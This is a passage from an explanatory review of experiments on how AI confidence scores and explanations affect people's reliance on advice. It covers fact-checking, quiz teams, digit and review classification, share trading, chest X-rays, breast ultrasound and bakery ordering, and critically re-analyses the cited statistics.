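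One of the paper's arguments for measuring self-confidence is weaker than it looks. In the group that saw the confidence figure, the advice significantly improved accuracy overall, but not when the researchers analysed the model's sure and unsure predictions separately. They call this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the whole data disappears or reverses within each part. But a result can also lose significance because each half of the data is smaller, which would explain this one. The breakdown by both the person's and the model's confidence is better evidence for measuring self-confidence.

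These results imply that a confidence figure helps a loan officer most when the officer is unsure and the model's confidence is high. They suggest that a low figure is less useful, because an officer who is already sure will probably keep their answer whatever the figure, and an unsure officer learns from "62%" only that the model is uncertain too. Explaining why the model is uncertain might give the unsure officer something to investigate.

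### How CLUE writes an explanation of uncertainty

Software can find reasons for a model's uncertainty by looking for conflicting passages in text. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) describes CLUE, a three-stage method that does this for a claim and two or more documents.

CLUE begins by measuring how uncertain the model is. The model assigns a probability to each of three verdicts: the documents support the claim, they refute it, or they do neither. The uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

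$$u = -\sum_{i=1}^{3} P_i \log P_i$$

If the model gives one verdict 98% and the other two 1% each, the entropy is 0.11. Probabilities of 73%, 17% and 10% give 0.76, and an even split gives the maximum of about 1.10. The entropy doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. It can be the same when contradictory documents split the probability between "support" and "refute" as when vague documents split it between "support" and "neither".

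The second stage therefore looks for the passages involved. Language models of this kind use attention, a set of weights that measure how strongly the model connects each word to every other word. Many components, called heads, compute these weights in parallel. CLUE selects the head in the model's final layer that matters most to the verdict. It then takes that head's weights between words in the claim and words in each document, and between words in the two documents. A clustering algorithm groups strongly connected words, and neighbouring words in a group become a span, such as "will never generate the energy invested". CLUE then pairs the connected spans and scores the strength of each connection. Another language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

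In the last stage, CLUE puts the three highest-scoring pairs into a prompt, along with three worked examples. The original model then generates its verdict and an explanation of how each agreement or conflict raised or lowered its certainty. A variant of CLUE also greatly reduces the model's attention to words outside the chosen spans during generation.

These stages don't guarantee that the explanations give the real reasons for the model's uncertainty. CLUE chooses its spans by their importance to the verdict, not to the uncertainty, and the labels can come from a different model. Sun and colleagues tested the explanations by inserting a random adjective or adverb into the input and measuring how much the entropy changed. A faithful explanation should be more likely to mention the inserted word when that word changed the entropy a lot. With a simple prompt that asked for an explanation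 of the uncertainty, this correlation was negative for all three main models on both datasets, between −0.03 and −0.13. CLUE raised it to between 0.005 and 0.10, which is still very weak. The explanations also mentioned at most 44% of the span pairs the model had received.

Twelve people then ranked explanations of 40 claims. Each ranking had three entries, two from versions of CLUE and one from the simple prompt. Sun and colleagues report that CLUE's explanations came first 67% to 78% of the time, depending on the criterion and the dataset, and those from the simple prompt 24% to 34%. The shares for CLUE seem to combine its two versions, and someone ranking at random would put a CLUE version first 67% of the time. CLUE's share was 68% for overall quality, 73% for helpfulness and 76% for avoiding redundancy. People may have found CLUE's explanations somewhat more helpful and less repetitive,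 but the figure for overall quality is hardly better than chance.

CLUE also covers only uncertainty from conflicting evidence. It could explain the doubt about a borrower with steady income and two missed payments if both facts appeared in the documents. It would help little with the beekeeper whose application is unlike anything in the training data, because that uncertainty comes from a lack of similar examples.

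A counterfactual explanation of confidence might suit the beekeeper better. It describes a change that would have made the model more or less sure, rather than one that would have flipped the prediction. On the loan screen, it might read "with three more years of accounts, the model's confidence would have been 80% instead of 62%". Anyone with access to the model can check this by changing the input and running the model again, while a written account of conflicting phrases is harder to check. The explanation also suggests what the loan officer could ask for next. But it describes only how the model behaves. The confidence could rise for a bad reason, and an officer who requests the extra accounts may find that they lower it.

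### Whether an explanation of uncertainty changes decisions

Warren and colleagues tested explanations made with CLUE on 208 native English speakers, recruited online and split into groups of 69 or 70. The researchers lightly edited the explanations so that those for the same claim were similar in length and stated the reasons clearly. Each participant assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking sites, with five minutes for each. For each claim, they saw the AI's verdict, its certainty and the message for their group, and could click to open the two documents the AI had used.

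Participants had to choose between "use AI prediction" and "do more research". The researchers had first asked whether the claim was true or false, but changed the question because people in a pilot concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. The new question is closer to a real decision about whether to trust a tool. It also makes mistakes harder to define, because doing more research on a correct prediction wastes time but doesn't lead to publishing a false verdict.

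The AI was right about four claims and wrong about four. Its certainty was above 50% for two of the right predictions and two of the wrong ones, and below 50% for the rest, so certainty did not indicate correctness in this set. The table shows how often people used the predictions and how useful they found the message, from 1 to 7. An appropriate choice means using a right prediction or doing more research on a wrong one. The figures for appropriate choices are averages calculated from the first two rows.

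| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | Figure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions used | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Wrong predictions used (overreliance) | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Appropriate choices | 70% | 68% | 69% |
| High-certainty predictions used | 58% | 66% | 64% |
| Low-certainty predictions used | 46% | 50% | 44% |
| Usefulness at high certainty | 5.15 | 5.43 | 5.07 |
| Usefulness at low certainty | 4.81 | 4.80 | 4.33 |

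Across the groups, people used 63% of the high-certainty predictions and 47% of the low-certainty ones, even though half of each were wrong. The explanations did not change how often people used the AI's predictions. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes a later version of the paper and adds a separate test of overreliance, on which the three groups also did not differ significantly (p = 0.307). Warren and colleagues had expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce overreliance, and the group that saw them did have the lowest rate. But the study was designed to detect medium-sized effects and could easily have missed a real drop of four to seven points.

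The published tables don't show how often people chose appropriately at each level of certainty. Based on the averages, the rate at high certainty could be anywhere from 41% to 87%, so the experiment doesn't establish whether explaining uncertainty helps people catch a confident mistake.

On a separate scale from 1 to 5, people rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful for judging the system's reliability (3.80 for uncertainty and 3.88 for verdicts) than the figure alone (3.32). But when the AI was uncertain, which is when a designer would most want to explain uncertainty, the two kinds got practically the same usefulness rating. Usefulness ratings fell less from high to low certainty in the uncertainty group than in the others, mostly because they were lower at high certainty than those for verdict explanations.

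The certainty figure may have confused some participants. The instructions described it as confidence that the verdict was correct, so a participant could reasonably read "false, 31%" as meaning that the claim was probably not false. But like Cau and Spano's low scores, the 31% can't be the probability that the verdict is right, because the most likely of three verdicts must have a probability of at least one third. The researchers derived the figure from the entropy. If they subtracted the entropy from its maximum and divided by the maximum, which is a common conversion, probabilities of 73%, 17% and 10% would produce a score of 31%. Participants may therefore have read that "false" was probably wrong when the model gave it a high probability.

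Some explanations also contradicted the certainty figure beside them. The AI gave 73% certainty to the false claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, but all three points in its uncertainty explanation were reasons to doubt that answer. For a true claim about the calories in a scone, all three points supported the AI's answer, yet the certainty was only 35%. One participant called some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused". This is fair, although the tea-bag explanation was a better warning than the figure, since a reader who ignored the 73% and followed the reasons would have rejected the wrong answer.

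### Why people turned to the evidence

After each decision, participants said what they had based it on, and could name several things. They named the evidence documents 68% of the time, the AI's explanation 52%, its verdict 41%, its certainty 31% and their own knowledge 20%. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. In this study the documents opened on the same screen, which took much less effort.

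Explanations partly replaced this reading. Of the people who saw only the figure, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% of those who saw an explanation of uncertainty and 57% of those who saw an explanation of the verdict. All three groups made appropriate choices about equally often, so the explanations may have reduced reading without making decisions worse. People who saw explanations of uncertainty named the explanation almost as often as the evidence (59% and 65%).

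In Sun's thesis, people used the AI's prediction in 50% of the decisions for which they named the evidence and 64% of those for which they did not. When they named the evidence, they were slightly more confident in their choice but found the explanation less useful. The thesis gives the average usefulness as 5.36 with evidence and 4.73 without, which contradicts its own text, but the two numbers are probably swapped. Evidence featured in 68% of decisions, so the overall average of 4.93 is correct only if 4.73 is the average with evidence.

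Trust followed a similar pattern. People who trusted the system more used its predictions more often (a correlation of 0.43) and named the evidence less often (−0.29). The paper and the thesis report negative correlations between trust and using the predictions within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These are hard to reconcile with the overall 0.43, because average trust barely differed between the groups. They average −0.29, which matches the overall correlation for evidence, so they are probably mislabeled correlations between trust and using the evidence.

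Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence can help people assess AI output critically. That is plausible, but every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done without them. Participants who already doubted a prediction may also have been more likely to consult the evidence, as did one who wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

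The documents were also unusually good evidence, because several contained a fact-checker's conclusion. For example, the AI was 78% certain that a claim about woodland in Northern Ireland was false, while one of its documents described the claim as "backed by evidence". Anyone who read that sentence could catch the mistake without understanding the model's reasoning or its uncertainty. This may be why the explanations made so little difference. A loan officer has no document stating whether a borrower will repay, so explanations might matter more there, or the officer might be less able to spot a bad one. Sun's thesis adds that stronger models than Qwen2.5-14B may write more persuasive explanations of wrong answers.

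### Confidence and evidence in a quiz tournament

A study of people who knew their subject well also found that evidence was more useful than confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes two tournaments in which 23 experienced quiz players formed teams with 16 AI agents. Entrants in an open competition had built the agents using models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind the best models of 2026. For some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave the team's final answer.

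The players' first answers were right 43% of the time and an agent picked at random was right 59% of the time, but the final answers were right 82% of the time. An observer with quiz experience watched recordings of the games and noted what the teams relied on when they revised an answer. They relied most often on agreement between the agents (55%), then on the players' own knowledge (35%), and rarely on explanations (4%) or confidence scores (2%). Choices based on confidence were right 52.3% of the time. There were too few of them for that figure to be precise, but it fits the paper's broader finding that choosing the more confident side worked little better than chance when people and agents disagreed.

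One reason is that the scores came from different systems. In one question, the players had to find the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another answered nitrogen with 87%. If the first agent tends to overstate its confidence, its answer may be less likely to be right than the other's, and the players had no way to convert one agent's scores to the other's. But they could check the explanations. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the answer is element 7, nitrogen. The first agent had used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong. The players had already chosen nitrogen and kept it.

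Explanations that cited specific clues from the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. Gor and colleagues also tested whether each of 57 features of the explanations predicted that the agent was right, and whether it predicted that people would choose the agent's answer. People favoured explanations with quotations and with wording similar to the question. The best predictors of a right answer were a language model's judgments that the agent had understood the question and reasoned coherently. Only grounding in the evidence was among the top six predictors of both. So preferring explanations that cite the question served people fairly well, although a quotation can also make a bad argument look careful.

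In one round, an agent agreed with the players' answer and gave 95% confidence. The other agent gave a different answer with 80% confidence and cited the text of the question. A player said "I trust [System 1's] citation more", and the team switched to the second answer, which was right. If the team had followed the more confident agent, it would have kept the wrong answer.

These results are observational. Nobody assigned explanations at random, so agents that cited clues may have been better in other ways or may have cited them on easier questions. According to the observer's notes, teams that followed agreement between the agents were always right, but the paper reports elsewhere that teams sometimes gave up a correct answer when both agents agreed on a wrong one. When one agent confirmed the players' wrong answer, the players also failed to adopt an available correct answer 64.5% of the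 time.

On other questions, an agent could answer for the team without the players seeing its answer first. A wrong answer could lose the team points, so the players had to decide whether to mute the agent. They based this mainly on how well it had done recently. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on, although they chose the best moment only 9% of the time. The players were roughly estimating each agent's reliability from its record, which is close to what Zukerman and Maruf's participants wanted when they preferred "180 out of 200" to "90% confident".

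## How the same explanation works at high and low confidence

Suppose a loan screen always shows the three past applications most like the present one. These examples might help the officer when the model's confidence is 95% and mislead them when it is 62%, or the other way round. If so, a bank would have a reason to vary the kind of explanation with the model's confidence. Federico Cau and three colleagues tested this idea in two 2023 papers and gave different advice in each. One paper used handwritten digits and written reviews, and the other used share prices.

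### Three styles of reasoning

Cau and colleagues grouped explanations by the reasoning they leave to the user, following a scheme from the philosopher Charles Peirce. In this scheme, a complete argument has a cause, a rule and an effect, and someone who has two of these can infer the third.

An inductive explanation shows similar examples. If the model reads a digit as a 7, the user sees three other digits that it also reads as 7s and has to work out what they have in common. An abductive explanation highlights the parts of the case that counted most, and the user has to decide which of them best accounts for the answer. For a digit, the highlighting is a heatmap over the strokes. A deductive explanation gives the reasons and connects them to the answer, so the user only has to decide whether to believe it. For the digit 1, one such explanation was "it is represented as a straight line".

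On the loan screen, similar applicants would be an inductive explanation, coloured bars an abductive one and an if-then rule a deductive one. But explanations of the same type can look very different. The deductive explanation was a one-line caption for digits, a list of weighted words for reviews, and a set of thresholds for share prices. For reviews, the highlights and the lists came from the same method, which removes words and measures how the prediction changes. The highlights shaded the ten most important words in the text, while the lists gave ten words for each possible answer. Any difference in how they affect readers of reviews therefore has more to do with layout than with the model's reasons.

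### Digits and reviews

In the first paper, 659 people each classified one digit, and another 665 each decided whether one online review was good, average or bad. Everyone saw a neural network's answer, and most also saw one of the three kinds of explanation. The networks were right on about 99% of digits and 78% of reviews in ordinary tests, but Cau and colleagues picked much harder cases for the experiment. The network was wrong on half of them and unsure on half, and half were hard for people, meaning that no more than about 40% of a pilot group of 30 had got them right.

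Participants did not see the network's confidence, so it could affect them only through the case and the explanation. It had little effect on how confident they thought the network was. When the network was sure about a digit, 84% of the participants who saw explanations thought it was "very confident", and when it was unsure, 78% still did. The figures for reviews were 86% and 78%.

Even so, the explanations changed how often people agreed with the network, and the effect depended on the network's hidden confidence. The table shows how each kind of explanation multiplied the odds of agreement, compared with no explanation. If half of the people would agree without an explanation, a multiplier of 3.8 raises agreement to 79%, and one of 0.29 lowers it to 22%. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

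| | Digits, network sure | Digits, network unsure | Reviews, network sure | Reviews, network unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples | 3.8 | 3.7 | 1.1* | 2.8 |
| Highlights | 0.29 | 5.3 | 0.41 | 5.1 |
| Caption or word list | 0.98* | 1.4* | 0.99* | 2.7 |

Similar examples were persuasive in three of the four columns. Cau and colleagues conclude that examples persuade people whatever the network's confidence, but examples made little difference for reviews where its confidence was high. There may have been little room for improvement, because even without an explanation, the odds that people agreed with the network were nine times as high for these reviews as for the low-confidence ones. Participants didn't see the network's confidence, so its high-confidence answers must have looked more plausible, including the wrong ones.

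For digits, the persuasion made people less accurate when the network was confident. Examples cut the odds of a correct final answer to about a fifth of what they were without an explanation, and captions cut them to about a third. The harm from examples came from the network's mistakes. When it was confident but wrong, examples cut the odds of getting the digit right to about an eighth. This may happen because a network that misreads a 9 as a 4 picks out the 4s that look most like that 9, so a real resemblance supports the wrong answer.

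None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy on reviews. People agreed with the network about as often when it was wrong about a review as when it was right. Most were sure of their own judgement even on hard reviews.

Highlights had the oddest effect. They made people less likely to agree with the network when it was confident and much more likely to agree when it was unsure, roughly the opposite of what a designer would want. Cau and colleagues have no explanation for this and call for more research.

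The pattern could be an accident of which cases the researchers chose. The experiment used 24 digits, only one for each combination of explanation, difficulty, confidence and correctness. So when the network was sure, people shown heatmaps saw one of four digits, and people shown examples saw one of four others. If the network made an absurd mistake on one of the heatmap digits, agreement would have fallen whatever the explanation. The researchers chose the reviews in the same way. The same pattern appeared in both tasks, which makes an accident less likely, but the result would be much more convincing if each digit had appeared with every kind of explanation.

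### Advice based on agreement

A system can estimate its confidence in a new case but can't know whether it is right. Cau and colleagues therefore suggest that designers first measure the model's accuracy on test cases, separately for high and low confidence. If the model is accurate at a given level, the designer may want to encourage users to agree with it. If it isn't, the designer may want to encourage doubt. Their results suggest these choices:

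| | To encourage agreement | To encourage doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Model sure | No explanation or, for images, similar examples | Highlights |
| Model unsure | Similar examples or highlights; for text, any explanation | No explanation |

They accept that examples will make the model's mistakes harder to catch when it is confident, but expect such mistakes to be rare if the model is accurate enough. Whether it is accurate enough depends on who is using it. Officers who always agreed with the model would be exactly as accurate as it is, so more agreement is useful only where the model is more accurate than they are. A model that is right on 90% of its confident cases is worth following for someone who would get 70% of those cases right alone, but may not be for someone who would get 95% right.

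Following the advice would also mean using explanations to raise or lower agreement, regardless of what they tell the user about the case. A bank might highlight the features behind a confident prediction because highlights make people less likely to agree, which is a strange reason to explain a prediction. Cau and colleagues also recommend showing users the model's uncertainty. That seems sensible, but their experiment did not show it to participants, and the explanations might work differently beside a confidence figure.

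### Share prices

The team's other experiment did show participants the figure. In *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues asked 184 people to trade shares in a simulation. About half had a little trading experience, and the rest had none. In some tasks they had $100 and decided whether to buy a share, and in others they owned $100 of shares and decided whether to sell. They saw a price chart with five indicators, such as volatility and the mood of economic news, and a random forest's prediction of whether the price would rise or fall over the next week. Each correct decision earned them £0.50.

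Each person made four decisions, one without an explanation and one with each of three kinds. The similar examples were three past days with their prices, indicators and predictions. The highlights coloured each indicator red if it pointed to a rise and blue if it pointed to a fall. The rule listed the indicators that had passed certain thresholds, and how much less reliable the rule would be without each one. After exclusions, 734 decisions remained.

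The forest was right about 71% of the time in tests, but the researchers chose cases so that half of its predictions were wrong at both high confidence (75% to 90%) and low confidence (12% to 55%). As in Cau and Spano's loan experiment, many of the low scores can't be the chance that the prediction is right, but some participants may have read them that way and rejected the model's predictions.

When the model's confidence was high, people made the correct decision 43.0% of the time with similar examples, 52.5% with highlights and 50.5% with rules. When confidence was low, they did best with no explanation, at 52.4%.

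The paper's regression compares each kind of explanation with no explanation. At low confidence, the coefficient for highlights is −0.572 on the log-odds scale. At high confidence, a further 1.168 has to be added. Converting these into multipliers for the odds of a correct decision gives

$$\text{low confidence: } e^{-0.572} \approx 0.56 \qquad \text{high confidence: } e^{-0.572 + 1.168} \approx 1.8$$

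Highlights nearly doubled the odds of a correct decision when the model was confident and nearly halved them when it wasn't, though the second effect was not significant (p = 0.068). The published standard errors imply 95% intervals of roughly 1.03 to 3.2 for the high-confidence multiplier and 0.3 to 1.04 for the low-confidence one. The evidence that the effect of highlights differs between the two levels (p = 0.006) is stronger than the evidence that they help at one or harm at the other. Rules followed the same pattern, with multipliers of 1.7 at high confidence and 0.63 at low confidence. The analysis seems to treat each person's four decisions as independent, which could make these results look more certain than they are.

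At high confidence, highlights multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.8, but people still chose correctly only 52.5% of the time, about what they would achieve by guessing between buy and sell. Working backwards, people without an explanation must have been correct only about 38% of the time. The best result at low confidence, 52.4%, was also close to guessing.

It takes an unlucky pattern of choices to do much worse than a coin toss. Someone who always followed the model would have been right about half the time, and so would someone who always ignored it. To score 38%, people had to follow the wrong advice more often than the right advice. A second regression in the paper, combined with the few percentages that it reports, makes it possible to reconstruct how much advice they followed:

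| Advice followed | High confidence, right | High confidence, wrong | Low confidence, right | Low confidence, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 39% | 63% | 46% | 37% |
| Similar examples | 39% | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| Highlights | 46% | 41% | 33% | 52% |
| Rules | 55% | 54% | 39% | 55% |

(Accuracy at low confidence does not follow exactly from these figures, probably because exclusions left unequal numbers of right and wrong predictions.)

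Without an explanation, people followed 63% of the confident model's wrong advice and 39% of its right advice. This may be chance, or the charts that misled the model may have misled beginners too. Highlights helped mainly by making people less likely to follow wrong advice. With rules, people followed a little over half of the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

The table doesn't really support Cau and colleagues' conclusion that highlights and rules are suitable for evoking appropriate trust in a confident AI. People who follow right and wrong advice equally often are not telling them apart, and people who saw highlights still rejected more than half of the confident model's right advice. The explanations seem to have removed a tendency to follow the wrong predictions.

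The paper advises designers to show highlights or rules when the model's confidence is high and no explanation when it is low. This is the opposite of policies that show more when the model is unsure. The case for leaving out the explanation is weak, since neither highlights nor rules did significantly worse than no explanation at low confidence. Participants also ranked the explanation as the least helpful part of the screen at both confidence levels, below the charts and the prediction.

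### Why the tasks disagree

Across the experiments, similar examples were a poor choice beside a confident prediction if the aim was accuracy. The results differed most for deductive explanations, which made people less accurate on digits when the model was confident but seemed to help with shares.

Cau and colleagues think that the effort of using an explanation depends on the task and the data. People can compare four digits at a glance. But to compare a share with three earlier days, they have to read five indicators for each day, work out which ones matter and decide whether the similarity means anything, so they may well give up. Highlights and rules save effort by pointing to the indicators that influenced the model's prediction. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding in the maze experiments that explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking easier.

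Most people can look at a digit again and see that it is a 9, so an explanation can distract them from something they already know. The beginners in the trading task had little such knowledge to be distracted from. Highlights and rules for share prices also don't make the answer itself easier to check, just as a green bar for steady income doesn't show whether a borrower will repay.

The deductive explanations also differed in content. "It is represented as a straight line" describes the digit 1 in general, and the program that wrote it had learned from captions for each digit. The same explanation would sound just as reasonable beside a 7 that the network had misread as a 1. The trading rule was at least specific to the case, and people could compare its thresholds with the chart.

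The recommendations differ partly because success is defined differently. Those from the digit and review tasks are about raising or lowering agreement with the model, while those from the trading task are mainly about accuracy. The effects of highlights on agreement are more similar than they look. In the trading task, averaged over right and wrong advice, highlights lowered agreement with the confident model from about 51% to 43% and hardly changed agreement with the unsure one. The fall is in the same direction as for digits and reviews, but it counts as a benefit in the trading task because people were following so much wrong advice without an explanation.

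Judging a loan is more like judging a share than recognizing a digit, since the officer sees a table of figures and nobody can check the outcome until later. But loan officers have experience, and might get more from an example or a highlighted feature than a beginner would. Two experiments with doctors give some idea of what expertise changes.

### Chest X-rays

In 2024, the Radiological Society of North America published an experiment whose lead authors include Drew Prinster. In 2022, 220 American doctors took part, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor read eight chest X-rays and then saw advice that appeared to come from an AI but that radiologists had prepared. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two, with a stated confidence between 65% and 94%.

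Some doctors saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis, like the highlights in the earlier experiments. The researchers call this a local explanation because it concerns a single prediction. The other doctors saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. The researchers call this a global explanation because it shows how the AI makes decisions in general, but for the doctor it works much like a similar example.

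When the advice was right, doctors who saw the box gave the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw the typical X-ray. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. If both differences are real, the box raises accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice is right and lowers it by 2.5 points when the advice is wrong, so doctors would do better overall with the box if the AI is right more than a quarter of the time.

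When the advice was right, the benefit of the box depended on both the model's confidence and the doctor's expertise. For doctors who weren't radiologists, the box multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 5 at high confidence and made almost no difference at low confidence. For radiologists, it multiplied the odds by about 3 at low confidence and about 1.8 at high confidence, though the high-confidence effect was not significant. The researchers suggest that non-specialists find a precise box with a high confidence figure especially persuasive, while radiologists are especially sceptical of a typical X-ray with a low one.

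The finding for non-specialists is clearer than the one for radiologists, whose results point the same way at both confidence levels and whose difference between levels could be chance. Non-specialists may have done better because of the higher confidence number or because the explanations also changed with confidence. To imitate a real system, as RSNA describes, the researchers drew tighter boxes, which showed exactly where to look, and chose more classic examples when confidence was at least 80%. Below that, they used looser boxes and subtler examples.

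A real model's explanations might change in a similar way. If a network is unsure, its heatmap may spread over the whole image, so an interface that always shows the same kind of explanation can still give users less useful ones in uncertain cases. This could also have happened in the digit experiment, because the heatmaps came from the network.

The doctors also agreed with the advice faster when they saw the box, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. It would explain why the box helped when the advice was right, but it also suggests a risk when the advice is wrong, and two cases per doctor were too few to measure that risk properly. The doctors don't seem to have noticed these effects, since neither the kind of explanation nor the confidence significantly changed how useful they found the advice. A survey of their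 preferences would therefore not have shown that one format was producing more correct diagnoses.

Everyone in this experiment saw an explanation, so the results help in choosing between the two formats but not in evaluating the advice from the trading experiment to show no explanation when confidence is low.

### Breast ultrasound

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied a real model, but with only 28 clinicians. Most were radiologists, and the rest were oncologists or other breast cancer specialists. The clinicians classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant in five stages of ten images each. In the first stage they worked alone, and in the second they saw the model's suggestion. The third stage added the model's probability for each diagnosis, the fourth added the suspected location of the tumour,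 and the fifth added areas of high and low confidence to that location. The model was 81% accurate.

Low confidence scores made the clinicians more cautious. Compared with showing no score, showing one below 90% lowered their trust by 0.16 points and their agreement by 0.19 points, both on five-point scales, and they took longer to decide. Scores of 90% or more raised trust by 0.10 points, which was not significant (p = 0.169), although the paper's abstract reports that high confidence "substantially increased trust". The study counted even 89% confidence as low, so it provides little evidence about how clinicians respond when a model's confidence is very low.

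The abstract also reports that high confidence led to overreliance and reduced accuracy, based on a fall of 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.020). The same table shows a much larger fall of 8.7 points at low confidence, which is far from significant (p = 0.675). Both results could be right only if the estimate for low confidence were about 30 times less precise than the one for high confidence, but for the other outcomes the two are almost equally precise. Two of the numbers were probably swapped. If the percentages were swapped, accuracy fell by 8.7 points at high confidence, and the conclusion about overreliance is stronger than reported. If the p-values were swapped, the significant fall was at low confidence, and the conclusion is wrong.

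In a companion paper on the same clinicians, *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) report that accuracy was about 74% when clinicians saw only the model's suggestion, and practically the same when they also saw probabilities. Accuracy was about 7 points lower in each of the two stages that showed the tumour's location. In the last stage, clinicians also agreed with the model less, took longer and found its suggestions harder to understand than with the suggestion alone.

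Highlighting may have caused this decline, but so could tiredness or harder images, because every clinician went through the stages in the same order, ending with those that had the most explanation. The quality of the highlights may also explain why boxes helped on chest X-rays and highlighting did not help here. A highlight in the wrong place could well be worse than none, and while three expert radiologists drew the boxes on the X-rays, the ultrasound model had to locate the tumour itself after training on 780 images.

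Because of the order of the stages, the study also cannot show whether a marked location helps more at high or low confidence. Rezaeian and colleagues analysed confidence and explanations separately. The first set of suggestions had no scores, so the images with scores came later, and most of them also had a location marked on them. Any effect of the scores therefore cannot be separated from the effects of the locations and the order.

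### When the outcome itself is uncertain

A model can give good advice even when it can't predict what will happen. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues created this kind of uncertainty in a 2022 experiment, described in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, which was published in the proceedings of a Hawaii conference in 2024. They analysed data from 609 people who ran an imaginary bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order. Daily demand was random, ranging from 450 to 550 loaves for some participants and from 50 to 950 for others.

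In each of 30 rounds, most participants first chose an order themselves and then saw a recommendation from an algorithm that learned from past sales. They could keep their own order or take the algorithm's. By the end, its recommendations were within about 3% of the best possible order. One group received no details about the algorithm. Others read why it made its recommendations, saw step by step how it calculated them, or got both explanations. Another group saw a running total of the algorithm's profits beside their own.

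People took the recommendation in 48.3% of rounds when demand varied widely and 37.5% when it was steady. Yet they trusted the AI less when demand varied, at 3.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.82. A designer would draw opposite conclusions from these two measures of acceptance. Altintas and colleagues suggest that people whose own guesses kept failing relied on the algorithm without really trusting it. Following it consistently would have raised profits by about 27% on average when demand varied widely, compared with 3% when it was steady.

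Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people use it more. Those who saw the calculation took its recommendations about 7 percentage points less often than those who got no details, though this difference could be due to chance. With both explanations, the drop was about 9 points and statistically significant. Altintas and colleagues think people who could follow the calculation believed they could do better themselves. Only 8.5% of all participants earned more than the algorithm.

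The effect of the explanations did not differ significantly between steady and variable demand. The estimated differences were at most about 6 points, but their standard errors were 7 or 8 points, so even a 15-point difference could have gone undetected. The effect could therefore depend fairly strongly on uncertainty, or not at all.

The uncertainty in this experiment also differs from low model confidence. It was aleatoric, came from the customers, and stayed the same throughout. The algorithm did not report how confident it was in each recommendation. The digit and trading experiments instead sorted their cases by epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. A rule for explaining predictions when the model was trained on few similar cases might be useless when the outcome is random.

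Random outcomes also make good advice hard to recognise. The best order for a shop whose demand ranges from 50 to 950 loaves will look wrong on most days. When demand varied widely, people used the algorithm a lot at first, then about one percentage point less with each round. Altintas and colleagues suspect people judged the algorithm by how well it matched each day's demand, although it was designed to earn the most over time.

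The running total of profits addressed that concern more directly than an explanation of the calculation. When demand varied widely, people who saw the total rated their trust in the AI at 4.48 on average, compared with 3.49 for those who got no details. They also took its recommendations slightly more often, but the difference was not significant. The researchers recruited this group in September 2022, four months after the others, so some of the difference in trust could come from who took part.

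## Rules for changing the explanation with the model's confidence

A bank could make its loan screen respond to the model's confidence with a short rule:

1. Make a prediction and compute the model's confidence in it.
2. Adjust the confidence using past cases with known outcomes, so that it is calibrated.
3. Compare it with a threshold, such as 80%.
4. If it is above the threshold, show one kind of explanation. If it is below, show another.

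Above the threshold, designers usually propose giving the reasons for the prediction. They disagree about what the officer should see below it.

### Options for low confidence

Suppose the prediction is "likely to repay, 62%". The screen could show reasons for both answers, such as the applicant's steady income and two missed payments, so that the officer can weigh them. An ordinary explanation gives only the reasons for the model's answer, which can make a weak prediction look strong.

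The screen could instead explain why the model is unsure, which might show the officer what to check. But in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, such explanations did not change how often people used the AI's predictions, and they don't seem to have made people more doubtful either. Sun reports that when the AI's certainty was low, people's confidence in their own decisions averaged 5.68 out of 7, whether they saw an explanation of the uncertainty or only the certainty figure.

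Cau and colleagues preferred to show no explanation when the model's confidence was low, at least for share trading. If explanations persuade users to accept weak predictions, omitting them removes that influence.

The bank could also withhold the prediction itself, since officers can't overrely on advice they never see. But they would lose a lot of useful advice, because a calibrated yes-or-no model that is 62% sure is still right 62% of the time. Withholding the advice helps only officers who would do better alone than with it. Under the rule that Cohen and colleagues calculated for visual puzzles, the person also decided the unclear cases, but the model decided the clear ones.

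### A test of two-sided explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations that argue for both answers on 1,626 people. Some participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews was positive or negative, some did the same for 50 book reviews, and the rest answered 20 law-school admission questions with four options each. The advice came from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model far weaker than those of 2026.

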